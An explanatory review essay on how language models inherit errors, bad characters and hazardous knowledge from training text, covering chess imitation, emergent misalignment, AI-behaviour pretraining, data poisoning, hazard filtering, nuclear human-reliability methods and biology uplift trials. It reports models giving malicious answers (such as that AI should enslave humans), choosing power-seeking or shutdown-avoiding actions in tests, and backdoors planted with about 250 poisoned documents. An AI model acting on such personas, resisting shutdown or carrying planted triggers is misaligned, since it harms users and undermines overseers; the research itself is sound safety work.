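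*Belief Dynamics*, by Bigelow and colleagues, treated examples in a prompt as evidence for a character. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) extends this idea to a model's own earlier answer. This account fits the finding that answers get steadily worse as mistakes accumulate. It explains less well why a draft that the prompt labels as wrong still makes the next answer worse, since a careful author who has just rejected a draft should be as likely as ever to get the next one right. Plain copying of whatever the text contains probably contributes too.

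Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering correctly when questions came with planted errors. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy on questions with errors was 43% to 60% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. On one set of science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, a small Qwen model scored 91.5% after this training and 14.4% after the ordinary kind. Like DAgger, the method trains a model to handle the situations that mistakes lead to. But it didn't reliably help the models correct their own mistakes, perhaps because those tend to occur on problems they can't solve.

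### Chess players who are better than their teachers

Imitation can also remove mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the moves in human chess games, supplied as plain text from a public collection of about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another only on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They didn't give the models a board or the rules, or reward them for winning.

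At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. At a temperature of one they didn't surpass those players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting they can't. A perfect imitator in that setting plays each move as often as the group it imitates does, so its average result equals the group's average, which can't exceed the best member's.

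A low temperature changes this because it works like a vote. Suppose three technicians at the plant read the same gauge, and each misreads it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them err, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Training a model on thousands of their readings is like polling them many times. At a temperature of one, the model gives a wrong reading 10% of the time, as they do, but near zero it always gives the most common reading, which is the right one.

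The right answer can win even if most voters don't know it. Suppose only one of the three can read a gauge and the other two guess among ten possible values. The right value then gets (100% + 10% + 10%) / 3 = 40% of the votes, and each wrong value gets under 7%. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for experts who are each good at different things.

Voting helps much less when the technicians share a source of error. Suppose all three use a manual with a misprint that makes them all give the same wrong reading 5% of the time. Their other errors are independent and bring each technician's total error rate to 10%.

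| Source of the errors | One technician | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10% | 2.8% | close to 0% |
| Half from the misprint | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| All from the misprint | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding voters cannot remove the misprint. *TruthfulQA* tests much the same situation, since its questions target false beliefs that many writers share.

The chess results fit this explanation fairly well. A low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. That pattern would be expected if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at different moments. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games, and suggest that stronger players'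 remaining errors are more alike. They argue that random lapses may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

They also found that several ordinary language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. They stress that the method only removes errors and provides no evidence that a model can find ideas its teachers didn't have.

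Later experiments on voting have had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B gradually got worse as it repeatedly revised its own solution, but that accuracy rose steadily when they took the majority answer from separate attempts. Sinha and colleagues gained very little from voting at each turn of the running-total task. All the votes came from one model continuing the same history, so its errors were probably far from independent.

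### When copying wins and when averaging wins

Lowering the temperature removes a model's mistakes only if the right answer is still the most likely single answer after the prompt. Suppose that at a temperature of one, a model is right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over nine wrong answers. At a temperature near zero, it is always right. Now suppose the prompt contains one of those wrong answers, which raises that answer's probability to 45% and leaves 15% for the other eight. The model is still right 40% of the time at a temperature of one, but near zero it is always wrong.

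Errors therefore average out when they are scattered, as when different chess players blunder at different moments. But the model copies an error when the context points to it, as a planted answer or a history of wrong totals does, and a majority vote among answers to that same prompt can then make the error more likely. In the plant's log, a vote would make shortcuts rarer if they started at 30% and more common if they started at 60%, much as a low temperature does.

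Starting again from a clean prompt removes the errors that the old one suggested, and comparing separate attempts can then correct errors that only a few of them contain. Neither step corrects errors that most of the training text shares. Correcting those requires better evidence than what people usually write, such as the result of running a program or an inspector's reading of a gauge.

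## Experiments on rare training text: bad characters and dangerous knowledge

A prompt can select a rare kind of author only if the model has learned something in training about how such authors write. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, a bad component that starts with zero weight stays at zero. Buggy code and popular myths are so common that every large model has trained on many examples. Malicious characters and hazardous facts are much rarer, so a model might not learn them. Experiments suggest that models do learn the characters. Whether a model learns a hazardous fact depends largely on how often the fact appears in the training data and whether someone removed it before training.

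### Insecure code and malicious answers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI trained several assistant models to write bad code, an experiment described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. They collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a routine piece of programming and an assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentions the flaw. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on these examples. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples.)

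The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, for instance, it replied that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

Control experiments help explain this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code. Bayes' rule suggests a reason for the difference, since someone who silently adds a security flaw to a stranger's program is much more likely to mean harm than someone who writes the same flaw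 for a class.

Betley and colleagues also compared their code-trained model with models fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. The code-trained model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than those models did, yet it refused when the researchers asked how to make an incendiary weapon. So training on code had done something other than remove the model's restraint.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave malicious answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked for code. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, took this as a sign that larger models might be more vulnerable. But size can't be the only factor, because later researchers produced the effect in models with under a billion parameters. Training on bad medical or financial advice also produced malicious answers more often than training on insecure code, up to 40% of the time.

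### Where the malicious character comes from

Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The leading explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model malicious on unrelated questions, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers through reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Because a reward is only a number and contains no malicious text to copy, Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

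To find it, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many patterns, called features, that often correspond to a recognisable topic or style. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The feature that most strongly controlled malicious answers was one they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In ordinary documents, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

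"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters from its training text, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like the characters who would write such code, in other ways as well. Some of the reasoning models produced the phrase "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

In training sets of 6,000 examples, the effect appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which tests of the model's answers showed no problem. It took very few good examples to undo the effect. In a model that had become malicious, 35 short training steps on secure code cut the rate of malicious answers to 0.1%.

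In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the kind of text that such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave malicious answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. In one model without this fine-tuning, strengthening a single feature raised the rate of malicious answers to 62%.

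They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features most strongly, and found descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. These results fit OpenAI's explanation well, but they don't prove that such text taught the models their malicious characters, partly because the developers haven't published the models' training data.

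The next experiment gives more direct evidence of what happens when a model merely reads such text. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the human-written documents they had found, after tidying them and adding a suitable question to each. The highest rate of malicious answers was 4.6%, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. They also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model on questions and answers inspired by random documents raised the rate to only 4.0%.

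Villainous content therefore matters, but apparently only when it is written as an assistant's answers or in a language model's own style. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant role to a character the model has already learned. If so, a model can be trained on many stories about villains without starting to answer users like one.

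The amplification argument is about prompts, though, and the evidence on prompts is less reassuring. Vetter and colleagues cite experiments by Nikita Afonin and colleagues (2026) in which bad examples from a narrow domain, placed in a prompt, produced emergent misalignment with no further training. They also cite critics who find the usual test for emergent misalignment unrealistic because it relies on a few open-ended questions and a language model as judge. In Afonin and colleagues' study, however, two people agreed with the judge's verdicts more than 90% of the time.

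It is less clear whether the amount of bad text in the original training matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world where every task has two versions of the answer, and later training favours the first. Raising the share of the second version in the original text from 32.5% to 100% had little effect on how widely misbehaviour spread from an easy task, but made it spread almost twice as widely from a hard one. Even the smallest share tested, however, is far larger than the share of malicious authors in human writing.

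### How training text portrays AI

Training text also describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and an assistant model has to respond as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves in that role. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI.

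The first model got ordinary text. The second got ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well when the stakes were high. These documents ranged from news articles to science fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant two courses of action. The harmful one would help it gain power, avoid shutdown or achieve something similar. Tice and colleagues based the artificial documents on about two-thirds of the questions and kept the rest separate, to see whether the effect carried over to new situations. The base models chose the harmful action this often:

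| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text chose the better action only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Extra stories about bad AI made the worse action slightly more common in the situations they covered, but not in new ones. Good examples had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, and worked far better than removing bad ones.

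Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training text had hardly any examples of an AI in that position. The plant's careful engineers, whose logs were clean, had the same problem.

The benefit remained after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about good AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model pretrained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to target in later training.

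Adding good documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so developers may not need to start from scratch. Average scores on general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

These were small models, with one training run for each kind of text and no reinforcement learning. They were tested only on choosing answers to questions, which is weak evidence of how an agent would act. Training on text about good AI also failed to protect the models from emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers removed emergent misalignment with a narrower approach, training on documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad in general.

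The experiment is more informative about a model's default character than about rare text, because each set contained more than seven million artificial documents. A few hundred stories would probably not have changed the results. But the amplification argument requires only that rare text leave a character that the right prompt can bring out, even if the default stays the same.

### Bad text with a label

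An older experiment tried to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) on text with a marker before each sentence showing whether an automatic scorer had found it acceptable. They then generated text by starting from the marker for acceptable sentences. A 2020 reply about the coffee-fetching robot had suggested a similar marker.

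The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The labelled model was also better than an ordinary model at resisting prompts that the researchers had designed to provoke offensive text. Labels gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than removing the toxic text did. They also worked better than training on unlabelled text first and correcting the model afterwards. A later project, *Safety Pretraining*, filters unsafe web text, rewrites some of it into safer accounts and adds examples of refusals.

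This result partly weakens the amplification argument, because the model learned to keep acceptable and unacceptable writing apart, so text it had read didn't have to appear in its normal output. But it also supports the argument, because the marker for unacceptable writing should select the offensive text just as effectively. The method also leaves any dangerous facts in the model, and someone may still be able to extract them with a cleverly written prompt. Leaving such material in the model may be tolerable for insults, which anyone can write, but it is more serious for knowledge that few people have.

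### How often a fact has to appear

Language models don't retain all of their training text, and training may use much of it only once or twice. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of about 500 billion, using some parts up to 3.4 times and others only 0.4 times on average.

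*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) tested how many repetitions GPT-2 needed to memorise a piece of text, using web addresses that appeared different numbers of times within a single training document. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced half of the tested addresses, and the smallest reproduced none. With a longer prompt and a more thorough search, the smallest reproduced only one address, which appeared 359 times.

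Recalling a web address is a harder test than recalling a fact that people express in many ways, because the address is useless unless every character is right. Recall of facts seems to improve gradually with the number of mentions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the probability of correct recall rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of mentions, so an increase from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as an increase from 100 to 1,000. This relationship appears early in training and strengthens later. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) likewise treats learning a fact as a curve, because there may be no clear moment when a model has learned it.

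*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested models of different sizes on the capitals of countries and found that larger models had memorised more of them, starting with those that appear most often in text. So rarity offers some protection against a model disclosing dangerous facts, but less as models grow.

### A few hundred documents

A model can learn a simple, consistent pattern from very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who could publish a few pages on the web could plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a particular trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

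With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with only 100. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The extra clean text made almost no difference, though many researchers had expected it to dilute the effect.

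When Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, and the attack eventually worked almost every time. Ordinary prompts would not reveal the behaviour, so this is an extreme case of the gap between how often a behaviour occurs overall and how often it occurs in a particular context.

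However, these attacks are easier for a model to learn than patterns in ordinary rare text, because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text and so is never followed by anything different. A remark about a silenced alarm can come from many kinds of author and be followed by many kinds of sentence. The attack's effect also weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

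More complicated behaviour seems to need many more examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to plant a more complex behaviour using 2,500 or 50,000 documents, it appeared in at most 1.4% of tests. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data when researchers planted a behaviour through fine-tuning, but that it usually took about 1,000. Adding clean text therefore won't reliably stop a model from learning a rare pattern, but 250 examples aren't always enough to teach it one.

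### A disclosure by mistake

Dangerous knowledge can become public without anyone intending harm. In March 2006, the US government set up a website for documents from 48,000 boxes captured during the war in Iraq. According to Physics Today's *US posts nuclear primer on the web* (2006), Republicans in Congress had pressed for the site, hoping internet users would find new evidence of the dangers Iraq had posed before the war.

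About seven months later, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained that some of the papers contained sensitive nuclear information. Broad (2006), in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*, reported for The New York Times that officials quickly removed two documents but left the rest of the site up for another two weeks. Officials closed the site in early November, after the newspaper told them of other experts' concerns. Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, notes that the government had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release.

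A language model trained on the public web could in principle learn from a mistake like this long after someone has corrected it. It is unknown whether any model was trained on any of these documents. If one was trained on a few copies, the recall experiments suggest it would be unlikely to reproduce much of them, although the chance would rise with the number of copies and the size of the model.

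The case also shows how hard it is to recognise dangerous text. The people who cleared the documents were presumably looking for sensitive material, but specialists still found some in them. Anyone who filters training text has to make the same judgement about hundreds of millions of documents, nearly always without a specialist's help.

### Removing dangerous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that can do this with little compute. They focused on biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself, to study the method safely.

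1. A program searches each document for terms from a list of words that are common in the unwanted material.
2. If it finds fewer than two of them, it keeps the document. This was enough to clear about 92% of the main training text.
3. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The strictest version skips the last step and removes every document that contains two or more of the terms. The small model made the filter more precise while using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

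O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Such tests can mislead, since always choosing the longest answer on the standard one scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered text scored about the same as random guessing, and they showed no noticeable loss of knowledge in other subjects.

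Filtering also made the knowledge difficult to put back, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training, perhaps because they leave the knowledge in the model.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. General knowledge, writing and programming didn't noticeably decline. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the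 test had little room to show an effect.

They also found that the classifier best at recognising hazardous text in artificial examples did not help as an extra check on real training text. Adding it to the pipeline left the model with slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without any filter.

Removing whole documents also misses short passages in otherwise harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore tried removing individual words and phrases, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

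Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model needed only one 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text as well as this one did. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one 30th of the computing power to match the filtered one. Both methods worked better as models grew, though even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards.

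Rathi and Radford found that a model didn't need dangerous knowledge to recognise a dangerous request. After training to refuse medical questions, the model that had never read the medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. They suggest that it only had to distinguish subjects it had read about from those it hadn't. In the experiments on characters, by contrast, examples of a bad choice and its rejection seemed to help. Removing text therefore looks more promising for keeping a model ignorant than for making it well behaved.

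Not all developers filter for hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for personal data and adult content and says that detection of individual harms will come later. Developers also have a reason to keep as much text as they can. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), with enough computing power, leaving low-quality text in the training data can work better than filtering it out. However, that result is about quality, not hazards, and Rathi and Radford's method loses much less of the useful text when it removes unwanted text.

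### What a filter can't reach

A filter can't stop users from supplying the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Similarly, if a user attaches a dangerous page to the plant's log, the model can work from it whether or not it read anything similar in training.

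A different safeguard, circuit breaking, did prevent this by training a model so that its internal processing of a chosen subject becomes scrambled. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model on the missing subject and put the summary in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues add that people who can find such a page can also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. The next section covers how much a model helps a novice in practice.

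Filters also make mistakes. A filter that misses 1% of mentions leaves about 100 mentions of a fact that appeared 10,000 times, but only one of a fact that appeared 100 times. If a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of mentions, even an imperfect filter should work well against the rarest knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that label errors weakened their filter, but that they could compensate by removing more text. They also mention a concern that models which learn efficiently may need only a few missed examples to pick up the filtered knowledge.

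The hardest problem is that a model might work out something dangerous from harmless facts. Early language models were poor at combining facts they had learned separately. Chang and Bergen report that training a model on "a robin is a bird" didn't make it more likely to say that robins can fly, although it could draw that conclusion when the first fact was in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites more recent work in which models were surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces of training text. It lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise in practice from text that passed a filter.

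Reasoning models can also combine facts by recalling one and writing it down. The fact is then part of the text they are continuing, so they can use it as they would a fact from the user. Filtering is also difficult when the same knowledge has good and bad uses, as in computer security, where defenders need to understand attacks. The filters in these experiments examine one document at a time, so they would keep two harmless papers even if a reader could learn something dangerous by combining them.

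## Evidence from biology, chemistry and nuclear work

Anyone who claims that a model is about as safe as a person in hazardous work needs to know how often people make mistakes in it. Engineers at nuclear plants have tried to estimate this for decades, using what they call human reliability analysis, because a reactor's safety depends on its operators as well as its pumps and valves.

Barbara Jean Bell of Battelle's Columbus Laboratories was the senior author of an early guide to estimating human error in nuclear plants. An analyst visits the plant, walks through the job and breaks it into tasks. The analyst gives each task a nominal error probability, the rate expected under ordinary conditions, and adjusts it for circumstances that make the task easier or harder. The last adjustment is for dependence, because someone who fails at one task may be more likely to fail at the next. Nuclear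 engineers were therefore accounting for context, and for errors that lead to more errors, long before people worried about language models.

### How conditions multiply human error

One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which dates from 1985. As Bell and Williams explain in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), it sorts work into nine types of task, each with its own nominal error rate. It also lists 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges how fully each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

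error probability = nominal rate × [(M₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

where M is a condition's maximum multiplier and A is the share of it that applies.

Suppose the plant's technician has to inspect newly installed equipment on Thursday, is running late and keeps getting phone calls, and that the nominal chance of missing a check is 0.1%. That rate and the shares below are invented, but the maximum multipliers come from HEART.

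| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Multiplier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 | 40% | 7.4 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 50% | 6 |
| Distraction | 4 | 20% | 1.6 |
| All three together | 748 | | 71 |

The chance of missing a check rises from 0.1% to 7.1%, and would be about 75% if all three conditions applied in full. HEART's multipliers make the 300-fold rise in the invented plant logs seem less implausible. The comparison is loose, though, because HEART estimates errors, and a technician who silences an alarm to save time does so on purpose.

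Tiredness increases errors less than one might expect. Bell and Williams estimate that losing 24 hours of sleep multiplies errors by 1.2, and that errors are 2.4 times as common at the worst time of day (around 3 a.m.) as at the best (around 4 p.m.). Boredom multiplies errors by about 1.4. By these figures, a careful engineer at the end of a double shift is less of a concern than the same engineer facing a deadline on an unfamiliar system.

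HEART's numbers are less certain than the formula makes them look. Bell and Williams and their colleagues reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources to check the multipliers, but only 180 papers met their standards. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence against the original figure. Each multiplier is also a worst-case estimate based partly on expert judgement. The analyst's choices also make a large difference. If a second analyst doubled all three shares in the example, the estimated error rate would be 33% instead of 7%. HEART is therefore more useful for comparing two situations than for finding the true error rate in either.

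In one method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts first search for "error-forcing contexts", which are situations that make mistakes likely, and experts then estimate how likely an unsafe action is in each one. A newer NRC method includes the human error data needed for the calculation. Both methods are meant to estimate what operators will do in a particular sequence of events, because their average behavior on quiet days is a poor guide to their behavior in an emergency.

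So a person's error rate can rise seventyfold with no model involved, and an accurate imitator's would rise too. But some of the causes, such as deadlines and phone calls, don't apply to a model. If it writes a hurried technician's next entry, it may make the errors of haste even though nothing prevented it from being thorough.

### What accident counts leave out

Laboratory accidents provide another baseline. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that counted 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 in which a pathogen infected a laboratory worker or escaped, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff were involved in 69.3% of the incidents, or about 214. In the early 2000s there were six documented escapes of the SARS virus from high-security laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them from the same Chinese laboratory.

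These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many procedures people carried out safely in the same period. The counts are also too low. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* describes a series of American studies from 1935 to 1978 that collected 4,079 reports of infections. Robert Pike, who worked on them, concluded in another study that only 64% of reported infections had been published. Even the full set of reports leaves out infections that nobody reported or recognised. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no list of such events is complete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on self-reporting.

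*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Choosing expert demonstrators, as the reassuring argument recommends, therefore wouldn't reduce the failures to zero. The incidents don't show that experience increases the risk, since experienced people presumably do most of the work.

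The gaps in reporting also affect what a language model can learn. Written procedures describe the proper way to do a job, and scientists who skip a step rarely record it. A model may therefore pick up better habits from text than it would from watching people work. But skilled staff also take some precautions that they never write down, and a model that learns only from text will miss those.

### Whether models recognise laboratory hazards

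Chawla, Zhang and their co-authors (2024) built LabSafety Bench to test how well models, including some that can read images, identify hazards and assess risks in laboratories. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards. On a sample of the multiple-choice questions, people who answered from memory averaged 65.5%, and the best of them scored 83%. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't show whether the models or the people were safer. The models date from about late 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

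In *LABSHIELD (2026)*, a newer test, human experts did better than all 25 models. The models' scores fell by an average of 32% from multiple-choice questions to more open tasks, in which they had to base a decision on what an image showed. Models that reasoned before answering were more consistent and underestimated hazards less often. Models that were good at spotting unsafe details also made much safer decisions.

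A model that can pick the right rule in an exam but overlooks the reason to apply it has a problem with perception or attention, which doesn't look much like copying bad habits. To find out whether models repeat common unsafe practice, researchers would have to compare their wrong answers with the mistakes people usually make, as Guo and colleagues did for software bugs. Researchers could also give the models a record full of shortcuts and see what they write next. A safety exam with ordinary questions measures something closer to the overall error rate.

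An imperfect model can still help warn people. Suppose a technician misses a third of the hazards in a room and a model misses three in ten. If their misses are independent, both will overlook only one hazard in ten. If the model misses only hazards that the technician also misses, both will overlook three in ten. Three in ten will also be missed if the technician trusts the model and stops looking. Chawla, Zhang and their co-authors worry about this last case, in which an "illusion of understanding" leads researchers to overestimate how reliable a model is.

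### Novices with and without a model

Knowledge that prevents accidents can also help someone cause harm. Researchers measure the help a model gives as uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* describes as an increase in human capability from access to AI. They usually give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do.

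*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for a sensitive piece of virology, with goals but no instructions. The models ran without the separate safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

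Four people with models completed the three central tasks, and so did five people without them.

| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result in the first row is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models raising it more than two and a half times. If models truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would miss the effect more often than not. So few people finished that one or two successes could have changed the result.

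Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The pooled estimate in the last row gives an 86% probability that models help with a typical task, although Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial. These results suggest that models gave modest help, particularly in getting started, but rarely enough for people to finish the work.

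The participants' experience helps to explain why. Models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a harder task they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the trial, participants with a model came to think it helped them less, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped.

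*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Across eight sets of biosecurity tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts with only the internet, and the novices with models beat those experts on three.

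The two trials can be reconciled by the difference in their tasks. A correct answer completes a computer task, but laboratory work also requires someone to use unfamiliar equipment and notice when something has gone wrong, and much of that skill comes from practice. In Zhang's trial, models working alone also often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were limiting the results. Both trials thus measured what novices managed to get out of a model, which was less than the model could provide. Better users or more independent models could change the result without any new dangerous knowledge in the training text.

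For the dispute about imitation, the computer tasks are the more troubling evidence. A novice who uses a model gains access to what specialists wrote. If the novice's ignorance prevented harm, a model that copies those specialists perfectly removes that protection. The reassuring argument is based on comparing a model with the people who wrote its training text, so it does not cover this case. The laboratory trial shows that other obstacles remain, at least with the models of mid-2025.

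### Scoring above the experts

The comparison with people is most lopsided on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving problems in virology laboratories. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, virologists answered 22.1% of the questions correctly within their own areas of expertise, and the best model in the original test reached 43.8%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports a score of 58% on an updated version of the test. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.)

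A model trained on virologists' writing can outscore individual virologists because each of them knows only part of what they have collectively written. The model can combine what many people get right, as did the chess models that outplayed the players they learned from, although later training probably helped here too. A system that draws on many experts need not share the average expert's gaps in knowledge, let alone the average person's.

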